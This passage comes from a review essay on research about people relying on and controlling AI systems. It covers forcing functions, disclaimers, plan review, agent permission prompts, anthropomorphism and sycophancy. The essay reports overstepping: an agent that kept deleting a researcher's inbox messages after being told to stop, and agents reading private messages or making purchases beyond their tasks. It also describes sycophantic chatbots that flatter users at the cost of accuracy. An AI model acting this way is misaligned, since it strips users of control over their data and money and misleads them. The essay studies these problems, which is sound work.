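Reviewers scored the final replies on six yes-or-no questions about accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document. Replies averaged 5.77 out of 6 when the suggestion was sound and 4.34 when it was a hallucination. The forcing functions did not significantly reduce this gap. According to the paper's introduction, the forcing functions improved quality overall, but the improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079) and could be due to chance.

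There was little overreliance for the forcing functions to prevent. The instructions warned participants that the AI might be wrong and told them to check the document. Participants used text from the AI in 92% of replies when the suggestion was sound, but in only 13% (about 18 of 136) when it was a hallucination, so accepting hallucinations can't be the main reason scores were lower in those cases. Participants who were shown a hallucination also had no good draft to build on, and the hallucinations always came with the same four questions, which may have been harder.

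Ashktorab and colleagues describe a new form of overreliance, in which people append AI text to an answer that is already correct, even when the two conflict. In the hotel example, the AI wrongly replied that the employee could use the company card. One participant copied this and added the correct rule, which was to pay with a personal card, so the reply contradicted itself.

People sorting beer reviews into positive and negative have to choose between their own label and the AI's when the two differ, though they may choose wrongly. People writing in a text box can keep both answers without settling the disagreement. Making them write an answer first gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, but doesn't make them decide between the two. Keeping both may even feel cautious, since they don't have to discard anything.

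People may also abandon an answer they first wrote on their own. One participant initially wrote that they did not have the information, but after seeing a hallucinated warning about reduced benefits, they replaced that answer with a reworded version of the warning. Too few replies used hallucinated text to tell how common such cases are.

Ashktorab and colleagues also suggest that forcing functions can later increase reliance on AI. In tasks without a forcing function, participants who had to write first in their other tasks used AI text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. Those who wrote first might have been saving effort after the extra work. But the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), and the comparison was between different people, with only about 11 in each group.

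### A disclaimer, red words and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a much larger experiment with 400 US crowd workers and advice from GPT-4o. Each person answered two difficult law-school reasoning questions with five options and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw the advice and then answered again. One group saw GPT-4o's ordinary advice, and each of the other groups saw one of these versions:

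- **Disclaimer.** The advice ended with a reminder to verify it.
- **Highlighted uncertainty.** Words to which the model had assigned a low probability appeared in red or pink.
- **No direct answer.** The advice gave an argument without naming the option it supported, or a calculation without its last step.

The researchers arranged for half of the advice on the reasoning questions to be wrong. They then looked at cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer:

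| Advice on the reasoning questions | Good advice adopted | Bad advice resisted | Ratio of good to bad advice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| No direct answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

"Bad advice resisted" here includes cases where the person's own answer was also wrong. All three versions made people resist bad advice more often, although the difference for the disclaimer was borderline (*p* = 0.05). With highlighting and with no direct answer, people also seemed to adopt good advice less often, but those drops could be due to chance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

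Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by the ratio in the last column. The disclaimer was the exception to their general finding, as the only version that significantly improved the ratio (*p* = 0.04). It seemed to help people both adopt good advice and reject bad advice. But the ratio favors caution too much. Someone who adopts 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice scores 2, while someone who adopts 90% and 60% scores only 1.5, even though the first person rejects nearly all the good advice.

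The evidence that the disclaimer worked is also weak. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times, using three versions of the advice for the reasoning questions and three definitions of reliance for the estimates, so one *p*-value of 0.04 could easily be chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the estimates. It told people to verify the advice, but Bo and colleagues asked them not to consult outside sources. General notices have done poorly elsewhere, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people who see the same one in every chat may stop paying attention to it.

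In the jar task, leaving out the last step of the calculation made people much less likely to follow advice, whether or not it was helpful. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, people followed 67% of helpful advice instead of 91%, and resisted 43% of unhelpful advice instead of 15%. Some may have decided that finishing the sum wasn't worth the trouble. People also spent nearly twice as long on this version as on ordinary advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Highlighting added a smaller but significant amount of time, and the disclaimer added little.

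The extra thought didn't make people doubt their wrong decisions more than their right ones. Across all versions of the reasoning task, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had decided correctly. People who saw highlighted advice also rated it less accurate and less helpful than people who saw ordinary advice did, although the advice was equally good.

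### Questions about a writing assistant's plan

Some AI tools now show users a plan before or alongside the finished work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan would help people notice that something was wrong. In July and August 2025, 214 people in the UK and the US reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written in advance for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

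After a first look, each participant did one of the following:

- **Assumptions** (45 people). They picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed.
- **What if** (50 people). They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both** (59 people). They answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- **No question** (60 people). They clicked a button to proceed.

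Participants then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether it identified the fault. Overreliance on the faulty work was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference between them was statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from the people who were given no question.

According to the paper's summary, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". But the main comparison supports only the weaker claim that asking about assumptions worked better than asking "what if". It doesn't establish that either question worked better than asking no question.

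A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It gives an accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the group with no question. This reverses the order in the unadjusted results, yet the paper calls the two analyses consistent. The adjusted analysis also shows people doing better on tasks with faults, while the unadjusted results show them doing worse. The adjusted figures may be error rates, in which case the assumptions question may have helped, but the paper doesn't settle this.

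Dropout may also have made the groups less comparable. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started at nearly equal sizes, but 60 people finished in the group with no question and only 45 in the group with the assumptions question. If less motivated people were more likely to drop out of the assumptions group, those who stayed would look more careful.

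The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had tried both questions. Five had first focused on the draft, and the questions led them to look at parts of the plan they had not examined. One used the assumptions question to work out that the AI had relied on information that was not in the source material. Another said the what-if question interrupted their thinking. In the main experiment, people found the two questions together more helpful than either one alone, but using both did not significantly reduce overreliance.

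### Why are the results so mixed?

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies define success. Buçinca and colleagues considered forcing functions successful because they reduced overreliance, although total accuracy did not improve. Bo and colleagues also found less overreliance and no gain in accuracy, but they judged the interventions mainly by whether people became better at telling good advice from bad. The older finding about overreliance largely carries over to their experiment with GPT-4o, and so does the lack of a gain in accuracy.

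The comparison groups also differ. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered alone before seeing the advice, which is the "update" design that Buçinca and colleagues had tested as a forcing function. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this. Because nobody skipped that step, their experiment can show what a disclaimer or highlighting adds once people have thought about the question, but not whether thinking first helps people who use an LLM. Similarly, everyone who reviewed the writing plans had to rate them and write feedback, with the chance of a bonus for doing it well, whereas most people who use a chatbot at work do neither.

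Some of the newer interventions also do less, or very little, to make people think. A user can skip a disclaimer without thinking. Highlighted words are a form of confidence display, which Buçinca and colleagues had put in their comparison group. But weak interventions can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the direct answer made people work harder than any other version in Bo and colleagues' experiment and still did not significantly improve appropriate reliance.

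Differences between the tasks explain more. Forcing people to think can only prevent mistakes that they are able to find but would otherwise miss. On the meal photographs, people without AI found the right ingredient about half the time on the questions the AI got wrong, but almost never did when they saw its suggestion immediately, so there was plenty of lost accuracy to recover. On the law-school questions, people were right only 36% of the time before seeing any advice, and more thought might not have helped them. In the human resources study, people already rejected most of the hallucinations. If this explanation is right, forcing functions should also do little to reduce overreliance on predictive AI when the task is too hard for the user or the AI's mistakes are already obvious.

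The failures are also less convincing because the samples were small. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 participants and about 18 replies containing hallucinated text, too few to detect anything but a very large reduction. Bo and colleagues had many more participants, but each answered only two questions per task, and the reliance measures exclude cases where the advice matched the participant's first answer. About 170 reasoning answers per group remain, split between good and bad advice. These studies are weak evidence that forcing functions have no effect on people using LLMs.

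The appended text is the strongest evidence that the technique fails to transfer, because people who choose between labels can't append anything. A first answer can also influence the LLM, as seemed to happen when doctors gave GPT-4 their own opinion first. Both could plausibly make the older technique work less well with generative AI, but neither study showed how much harm they do. A direct test would give everyone the same questions and the same wrong suggestions. Some people would choose an answer and others would write one, and some in each group would try the question themselves before seeing the suggestion. If trying first reduced mistakes only among people who chose an answer, the written format would explain the failure.

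### When is an interruption worth the time?

A forcing function adds time to every answer, including the correct ones. Suppose a 30-second wait reduces overreliance by 16 percentage points, the average effect in the meal experiment. If the AI is wrong on 25% of questions, the wait prevents one accepted error in every 25 questions, which takes about 12 minutes of waiting. If the AI is wrong on 2% of questions and people behave the same way, preventing one error takes about 310 questions and more than two and a half hours of waiting. That may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for dinner recipes. This calculation also leaves out any good advice that people reject because of the interruption.

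Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using forcing functions only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Ashktorab and colleagues similarly recommend them when the AI is not highly confident. Both suggestions are sensible, but they depend on knowing which answers are doubtful. If an LLM were highly confident in a wrong answer, it would not trigger the forcing function, and the user might take the lack of interruption as a sign that the answer is reliable.

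Microsoft has included forcing functions in its advice to product teams. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, an early review of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu recommend experimenting with them but warn that they can add mental work and lead people to reject good output. They also count critiques, in which an AI points out flaws in its own answer, as forcing functions. In one study they cite, such critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in summaries. Success with critiques is poor evidence that making people wait or answer first will work, because a critique gives the reader new information that a delay does not.

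The same review questions whether accepting a wrong answer is always the user's mistake. In an example it quotes from Fok and Weld, a person has historically been right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Relying on that AI when unsure is a good strategy, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong. A product that interrupted every answer to prevent such errors would serve its users badly.

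Microsoft later drew on its own product work in Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues' *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2025), which describes three design goals based on obstacles the team had seen in several studies. The goals, set out in Microsoft's guide for product teams, *Overreliance on AI*, are to give users a realistic picture of the system, signal when they should verify its output, and make verification easier. The guide lists forcing functions, such as confirmation dialogues and time to think, under the second goal. Both documents warn, as Microsoft's guidance on hedges does, that such measures can backfire. The guide gives no figures for how well any forcing function worked, so it is better evidence of what experienced designers consider worth trying than of what works.

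The advice to make verification easier matters because an "Are you sure?" box gives users nothing to check the answer against. The assumptions question at least directed people to a specific step of the plan. That may be why it did better than the what-if question, although Ghosh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

People who trust AI most may be the least likely to stop and think unprompted. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, workers with more confidence in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported putting in more.

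These self-reports can't show that confidence in AI caused people to think less. People may have trusted AI most on tasks that needed little thought, or learned from experience that it was reliable for a particular job.

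## Do principles of user control hold when people write prompts or delegate tasks?

Most older advice on control aimed to give users more of it, unlike forcing functions, which try to improve decisions by taking a little away. In a mail filter or a list of recommendations, control meant that users could start a feature, dismiss it, correct its mistakes and adjust its behavior. Because the feature did only one job, a designer could provide a button or setting for each of these actions.

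People who use a chatbot have the same needs, but they mostly have to meet them by writing. Suppose someone wants to cut a 20-page report to two pages for a board meeting. An older summarising feature might pick out the most important sentences and offer a slider for the length. A chatbot can probably write a better summary, but each kind of control works differently:

| Control | Summarising feature | Chatbot |
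|---|---|---|
| Start | Click "Summarise" | Describe the result: how long, for whom, and what must stay in |
| Dismiss | Close the summary | Ignore the draft, which stays in the conversation and can affect later ones |
| Correct | Put back a missing sentence | Ask for the budget figures back, then check that nothing else has changed |
| Adjust | Move the slider from 10% to 15% | Ask for "a bit more detail" and see what the chatbot adds |

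The user can ask a chatbot for much more than the slider allowed, such as a summary that keeps every figure and drops the history, but the effect of each request is less certain. Moving the slider adds sentences from the report without changing those already in the summary. If the user asks for a bit more detail, the chatbot could add one sentence, rewrite the whole summary or introduce a claim that isn't in the report.

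Editing the draft by hand restores exact control over the text, but it doesn't help much if the mistake began earlier in the conversation. For example, the chatbot may have assumed that the board would vote on the budget and built three drafts on it. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose letting users edit or remove an earlier exchange and continue from there on a new branch, with the original kept for comparison. They point out that deleting a passage from the screen doesn't change what the model receives, so later answers may repeat the deleted assumption. Their prototype lets people inspect and navigate the record of a conversation, but editing it is still a proposal, so nobody knows yet whether that works better than a follow-up message.

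### Learning to describe the result

Early studies of LLMs found that many people had trouble writing prompts. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) followed ten people, four of them professional programmers, as they tried to build a chatbot on GPT-3 using only written instructions. Participants tried ideas as they occurred to them but struggled to make systematic progress, and they tended to write as if they were instructing a person. Qian Yang, one of the researchers, explains in the Schmidt Sciences interview *Community Perspective* that telling ChatGPT to "be succinct" three times made short answers more likely. People were reluctant to repeat the instruction because it felt impolite.

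*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes similar trouble among 16 people who asked an LLM for help with unfamiliar software. Only two broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. One participant expected the LLM to work like a search engine. Participants saw little use in the prompting guidelines because they found it faster to keep revising their own prompts.

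*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) uses the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between what a person intends and a prompt that would achieve it. The board report can illustrate the gulf's three parts. The *capability gap* is not knowing how to set a goal that the model can achieve, such as whether to ask for a comparison with last year's report. The *instruction gap* is not knowing how to word the request. The *intentionality gap* is not knowing what to expect from the output, including what a good two-page summary would look like. In 2024, Tankelevitch and colleagues pointed out that prompting demands self-monitoring, such as working out why a draft is weak.

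Better models have probably narrowed the instruction gap, since users are unlikely to have to tell a current model three times to be brief. But a better model can't make a decision that the user hasn't made, such as what the board needs to know. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, still describes prompting as a skill that can challenge experienced users, but this is an informed opinion, not a measurement. A direct test would give comparable beginners the same tasks with GPT-3 and with a current model. Until someone runs one, the early studies are a better guide to why prompts fail than to how often they fail today.

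### Asking when in doubt

If a user leaves something out, the system can ask about it, as Horvitz's calendar assistant did when it was unsure. Horvitz treated the interruption as the drawback of a needless question. A recent experiment suggests that people may also check an answer less carefully after the system has asked them about it.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement. Half of the participants received the chatbot's recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then received a recommendation based on their answers. Every participant saw one sound recommendation and two that each broke a requirement. For example, if a participant needed a smart lock within a week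 and said they wanted to install it themselves, the chatbot would recommend a self-installed lock that took two weeks to arrive.

Participants could use the recommendation as it was or mark parts they wanted changed and write a request:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
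| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Fault identified in a written request | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except for how often people identified the fault. People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check, although they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant. Explanations had a similar effect, as they also made people accept more of both the right and the wrong answers.

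Part of the increase is a real benefit. When the chatbot asked no questions, its recommendation followed preferences that the researchers had picked at random, so people had good reason to ask for changes even when the recommendation met every requirement. Requests based on personal preference fell from 19% of cases to 11% when the chatbot asked questions first.

More worryingly, participants who answered the chatbot's questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the part it had not. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may have considered a part settled once they had discussed it. They also acknowledge that a paragraph matching someone's stated preference may simply look better to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under either one the user risks accepting a faulty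 recommendation.

The researchers had written the faults in advance, so the questions could not prevent any, though they might in ordinary use. People accepted 39% of faulty recommendations without questions and 52% with them. At those rates, questions would have to prevent a quarter of the faults to keep the number of accepted faults from rising, since 52% of 75 equals 39% of 100. People left the faulty paragraph itself unchanged in 57% of cases without questions and 66% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. By this narrower measure, questions would have to prevent about one fault in seven.

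Asking the board report's author who will read the summary could easily prevent that many misunderstandings, but asking about the font could not. So asking when in doubt still seems a sound rule for questions that matter. Zheng and colleagues add that the system should check the parts it asked about against the user's requirements, because users may look at those parts less closely.

### Help that nobody requested

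Horvitz's assistant also tried to time its offers, for example by waiting longer when a message was long. Zhu and colleagues likewise advise agents to keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied timing in ordinary work with an LLM-based assistant in Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains. In May and June 2025, 15 professional developers used it on their own projects for five days. The assistant offered to suggest improvements at three moments:

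| Moment of the offer | Offers | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| After the developer saved a finished set of changes (a "commit") | 155 | 52% |
| After the developer wrote a request that the assistant judged too vague | 35 | 46% |
| After the developer declined an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one compared them to advertising. Offers after a commit came when people had finished a piece of work and were ready to review it. This fits the older advice to wait for a natural break.

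The assistant also offered different kinds of help at these moments. After a commit, it offered to review finished code, and after a declined edit, it offered more help with something it had just got wrong. People may have disliked that offer of more help regardless of when it came. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

Opening a suggestion doesn't mean that it helped, either. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable. They took 45 seconds on average to respond to suggestions the assistant made unprompted, compared with 101 seconds in chats they started themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. But the measured time ended when a developer accepted or copied the code, so the shorter time could also reflect simpler suggestions or less careful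 checking.

Most of these developers used AI several times a day, yet one was surprised that "simplify" was too vague an instruction for the assistant. Regular practice had evidently not made prompts easy to write by mid-2025.

### Reviewing a plan and approving its steps

An agent that misunderstands a request can make a payment or delete a file, not just write a bad paragraph. Designers can give the user control by showing the plan before work starts or by asking for approval at each step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied these separately in an experiment with 248 people. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and carried out six tasks in a simulation.

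One group simply received the agent's result. A second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. A third approved each action as it came up, and could give feedback or choose a different action. The fourth did both. The agent's original plans were flawed for the first three tasks below and correct for the others. The figures are the share of tasks that ended with a correct result:

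| Task | No involvement | Edited the plan | Approved steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly, but three tasks show when involvement helped or hurt. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one. People could fix this only by editing the plan, and few did. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and letting people edit it made the results significantly worse. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People had a chance to catch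 this when they approved the steps.

Control therefore helped when people had it at the stage where the fault was, but at the other stage it mostly added work and a risk of introducing errors. A designer who doesn't know where an agent will fail can offer control at both stages, but people in the experiment found that more demanding. In the previous section's study of a writing assistant, asking people questions about the plan had no clear benefit over asking none.

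He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. Most trusted the flawed plans, and the researchers conclude that plausible plans mislead users. In the currency task, for example, none of the participants who could not edit the plan got a correct result, yet 80% to 89% of them trusted it.

The measure is less convincing for the other tasks because it scores trust against the quality of the plan rather than the outcome. It counted trust in the flawed credit card plan as a mistake, although the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time when left alone. Trust in the sound plan for Japan counted as correct, even though that plan led to a correct result only 6% of the time without user involvement. Some of the apparent misjudgements were therefore reasonable given the likely outcome.

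People may still want to be involved while an agent is working. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at points during the task to confirming it only at the end. This preference doesn't show that people catch more mistakes when they check during the task.

### Does approval become routine?

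An agent that asks permission for every action may not give the user the most control. Most requests are harmless, so people have a reason to pay less attention to them, as they do with a fault detector that gives mostly false alarms. They may then miss a harmful request.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. If these reports are accurate, many people save their attention for risky requests.

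Reading an approval request doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on what is in that file. Because the analysis covers only reports of mishandling, it can't show how often either problem leads to harm.

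Requests that seem harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. An office agent might be allowed to read the customer list and send email, but not to email the list to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence on which agent actions people approve. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond what those tasks required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

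One group had to approve or deny every action. In a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had screened the actions beforehand and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing for each whether the agent could always act, had to ask or could never act.

| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Set own rules |
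|---|---|---|---|
| Requests seen per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Protection was reliably weaker than in the group that approved every action, but the difference from the screened group was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

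The approval rate in the third group is somewhat inflated, because people who chose "never" did not see those requests. But this can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall, since the total includes actions that their rules blocked automatically. Yan recruited some of this group separately after the random assignment, so its members may have differed from those in the other groups.

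In both this experiment and the one on clarifying questions, people who had told the system what they wanted at the start were more willing to accept what it did later. They may have felt that the matter was already under control, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

The results don't fit a simple account of fatigue. The people who saw the most requests were the strictest, and screening out eight harmless requests did not make people noticeably more careful with the rest. But 18 requests in a little over two minutes may be too few for a habit to form, especially when some developers see hundreds in a session.

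Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counted any action that the assigned task did not require as going too far, but a participant might have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The study was also a simulation, so participants were not risking their own money or messages.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether people are reading permission requests. Researchers also need to know how many of the requests deserved a refusal. Salerno and colleagues cite as a sign of fatigue that users of the programming agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. In Yan's study, the group that decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unnecessary ones. If only one action in 50 had been unnecessary, the same people would have approved 93% overall (0.98 × 94% + 0.02 × 40%).

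### Stopping, undoing and setting limits

A user who approves too much might still interrupt the agent in time. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52% said they checked the result after the agent finished. Interrupting requires someone to watch, which takes some of the time delegation was meant to save. It also works only if the agent obeys. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

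Pressing the stop button on an older feature ended the process because the button was part of the program. A model may fail to follow a written instruction such as "confirm before acting", so other software has to enforce any limit that matters, for example by denying the agent access to the delete function until the user approves.

How easily users can undo an agent's actions also varies. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, and one interviewee relied on backups for this reason, but nobody can reliably take back a sent email or make a message private again after an agent has shared it. In the survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to give permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 69% were less willing to let it delete files. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether an action can be undone. They also suggest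 separating "not this action" from "not this approach", so that an agent doesn't respond to a refusal by trying the same thing another way.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the main ways to ask users for approval less often. "Always allow" saves the most effort but gradually widens what the agent can do unsupervised. An isolated workspace keeps the limits in place if someone has set it up correctly. Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one, but an agent can carry out a sound plan badly, as the trip to Japan shows. Interrupting only for risky actions could provide safety with less effort, but it depends on recognising the risk. Yan's screening model recognised the risk perfectly for seven scripted actions, but people still approved nearly half of them.

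The earlier aims of user control still apply when people write prompts or delegate tasks. People still need to start, stop, correct and adjust a system, and to have a say when it is uncertain. Some earlier methods also still work, such as discarding a chatbot's draft or editing it by hand. Methods that depended on a feature doing one predictable thing need replacing. Users have to describe in words a change they could once make with a slider, and correcting a conversation may require changing what the model receives as well as what appears on the screen. For agents, the evidence favours enforced limits on actions that are hard to reverse over a separate approval for every action, but nobody has yet shown that such limits prevent more harm in everyday use.

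## What new problems come with a humanlike conversational partner?

Researchers documented people's social responses to computers long before LLMs existed. As Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) recount in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, people in early experiments shared personal information in return for information from a computer, treated some computers as members of their own group, and applied social stereotypes to them. Technical knowledge does not reliably prevent these responses, which seem to be largely automatic.

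Díaz and colleagues distinguish *humanlikeness* from *anthropomorphism*, which people often confuse. Humanlikeness is a property of the design, such as a chatbot's apology for a mistake. Anthropomorphism is something the user does, such as concluding that the chatbot feels sorry. Either can occur without the other. People see faces in car headlights that nobody designed to look like faces, and a user can read a chatbot's apology without believing that the chatbot feels sorry.

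An LLM gives people more to respond to socially than a mail filter does, because it asks follow-up questions, expresses sympathy and refers back to what the user said earlier. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people can also mistake its polished style for reliability. Because the same chatbot will discuss a tax form and a failing marriage, overreliance can spread to emotional matters, where users can't check its responses against a known correct answer.

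### Machine, tool or companion

The way LLMs are described can change what people believe about them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this in November 2024 with 470 US adults who had no specialist knowledge of computing. Participants watched either no video or one of three, each less than five minutes long. All three videos gave the same basic account of how LLMs learn from data. One then presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

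Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far LLMs possess each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers grouped these into cognitive capacities (such as remembering things), emotional ones (such as having intentions) and physiological ones (such as feeling tired):

| Capacities | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

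The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. Even after the companion video, the average rating for emotional capacities was close to the bottom of the scale.

However, people who had watched the tool video trusted the output of LLMs more (4.77) than those who had watched the companion video (4.31). Evidently, people can believe that LLMs have richer minds without trusting their output more.

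In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional LLM that Kim and colleagues had used to study explanations. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half came with explanations that contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it did not detectably change reliance. People agreed with Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen.

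The machine video widened the gap in agreement between consistent and self-contradictory explanations. People who watched it agreed with Theta 87% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 57% when it contradicted itself, compared with 85% and 62% across all the groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of an LLM as a machine may help people stay vigilant. However, half of the self-contradictory explanations accompanied right answers, so agreeing with fewer of them shows greater scepticism but not necessarily better judgement.

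These results don't support the idea that seeing a mind in a chatbot simply leads people to overrely on it, at least for factual questions soon after a single video. The experiment varied only what people had heard about LLMs in general, not Theta's manner, and Theta never held a conversation. People who have confided in a chatbot for months may respond differently.

### What technology workers worried about

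Díaz and colleagues, all at Google, studied people who work with these systems. In October and November 2023, they held seven focus groups with 30 US technology workers, including engineers, designers, policy analysts and writers. Participants raised six hazards of humanlike AI: extra work, misplaced trust, believable fakes, worse user experience and social interaction, unequal knowledge of AI, and the replacement of workers.

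Some hazards went well beyond conversation. A policy analyst had left a job because AI-generated identity documents were arriving faster than the company could handle them. A user researcher now had to prove to the people she interviewed that she was a person. A content manager described an AI suggestion for an article on cleaning a microwave's filter, although people have to throw those filters away.

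Participants in different jobs noticed different hazards. Of the 35 remarks about fraud and abuse, 27 came from policy workers. Díaz and colleagues point out that engineers usually design the evaluations, which may therefore miss the hazards that other staff know best.

In the focus groups, "humanlike" also meant many things, including natural conversation, humour and the ability to do difficult tasks. One participant thought that ChatGPT's common comma errors made it seem more human. An instruction to make a chatbot less humanlike is therefore of little use to a designer unless it names the feature to change. The focus groups are good evidence of what workers worried about in 2023, but they can't show how often these harms occur. Only four of the 30 participants worked on training models.

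### An adviser that adapts to the user's opinion

Chatbots introduce the problem of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. A chatbot can do this because users' questions usually give some indication of their views. For example, "Was I right to leave the party early?" hints at the preferred answer. A classifier that judges beer reviews doesn't have this information, so its mistakes don't depend on what the reader thinks. Some predictive systems, such as music services, also adapt to people's tastes, but this changes what they recommend rather than their answers to factual questions.

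A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a person answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right. One adviser is right 80% of the time, regardless of the person's answer. Another would give the same answers but switches to the person's answer in half of the cases where they disagree:

| | Independent adviser | Adviser that gives in half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person's mistakes disputed | 240 | 120 |
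| Person's mistakes confirmed | 60 | 180 |
| Person's right answers confirmed | 560 | 630 |
| Person's right answers disputed | 140 | 70 |
| Adviser's accuracy | 80% | 75% |

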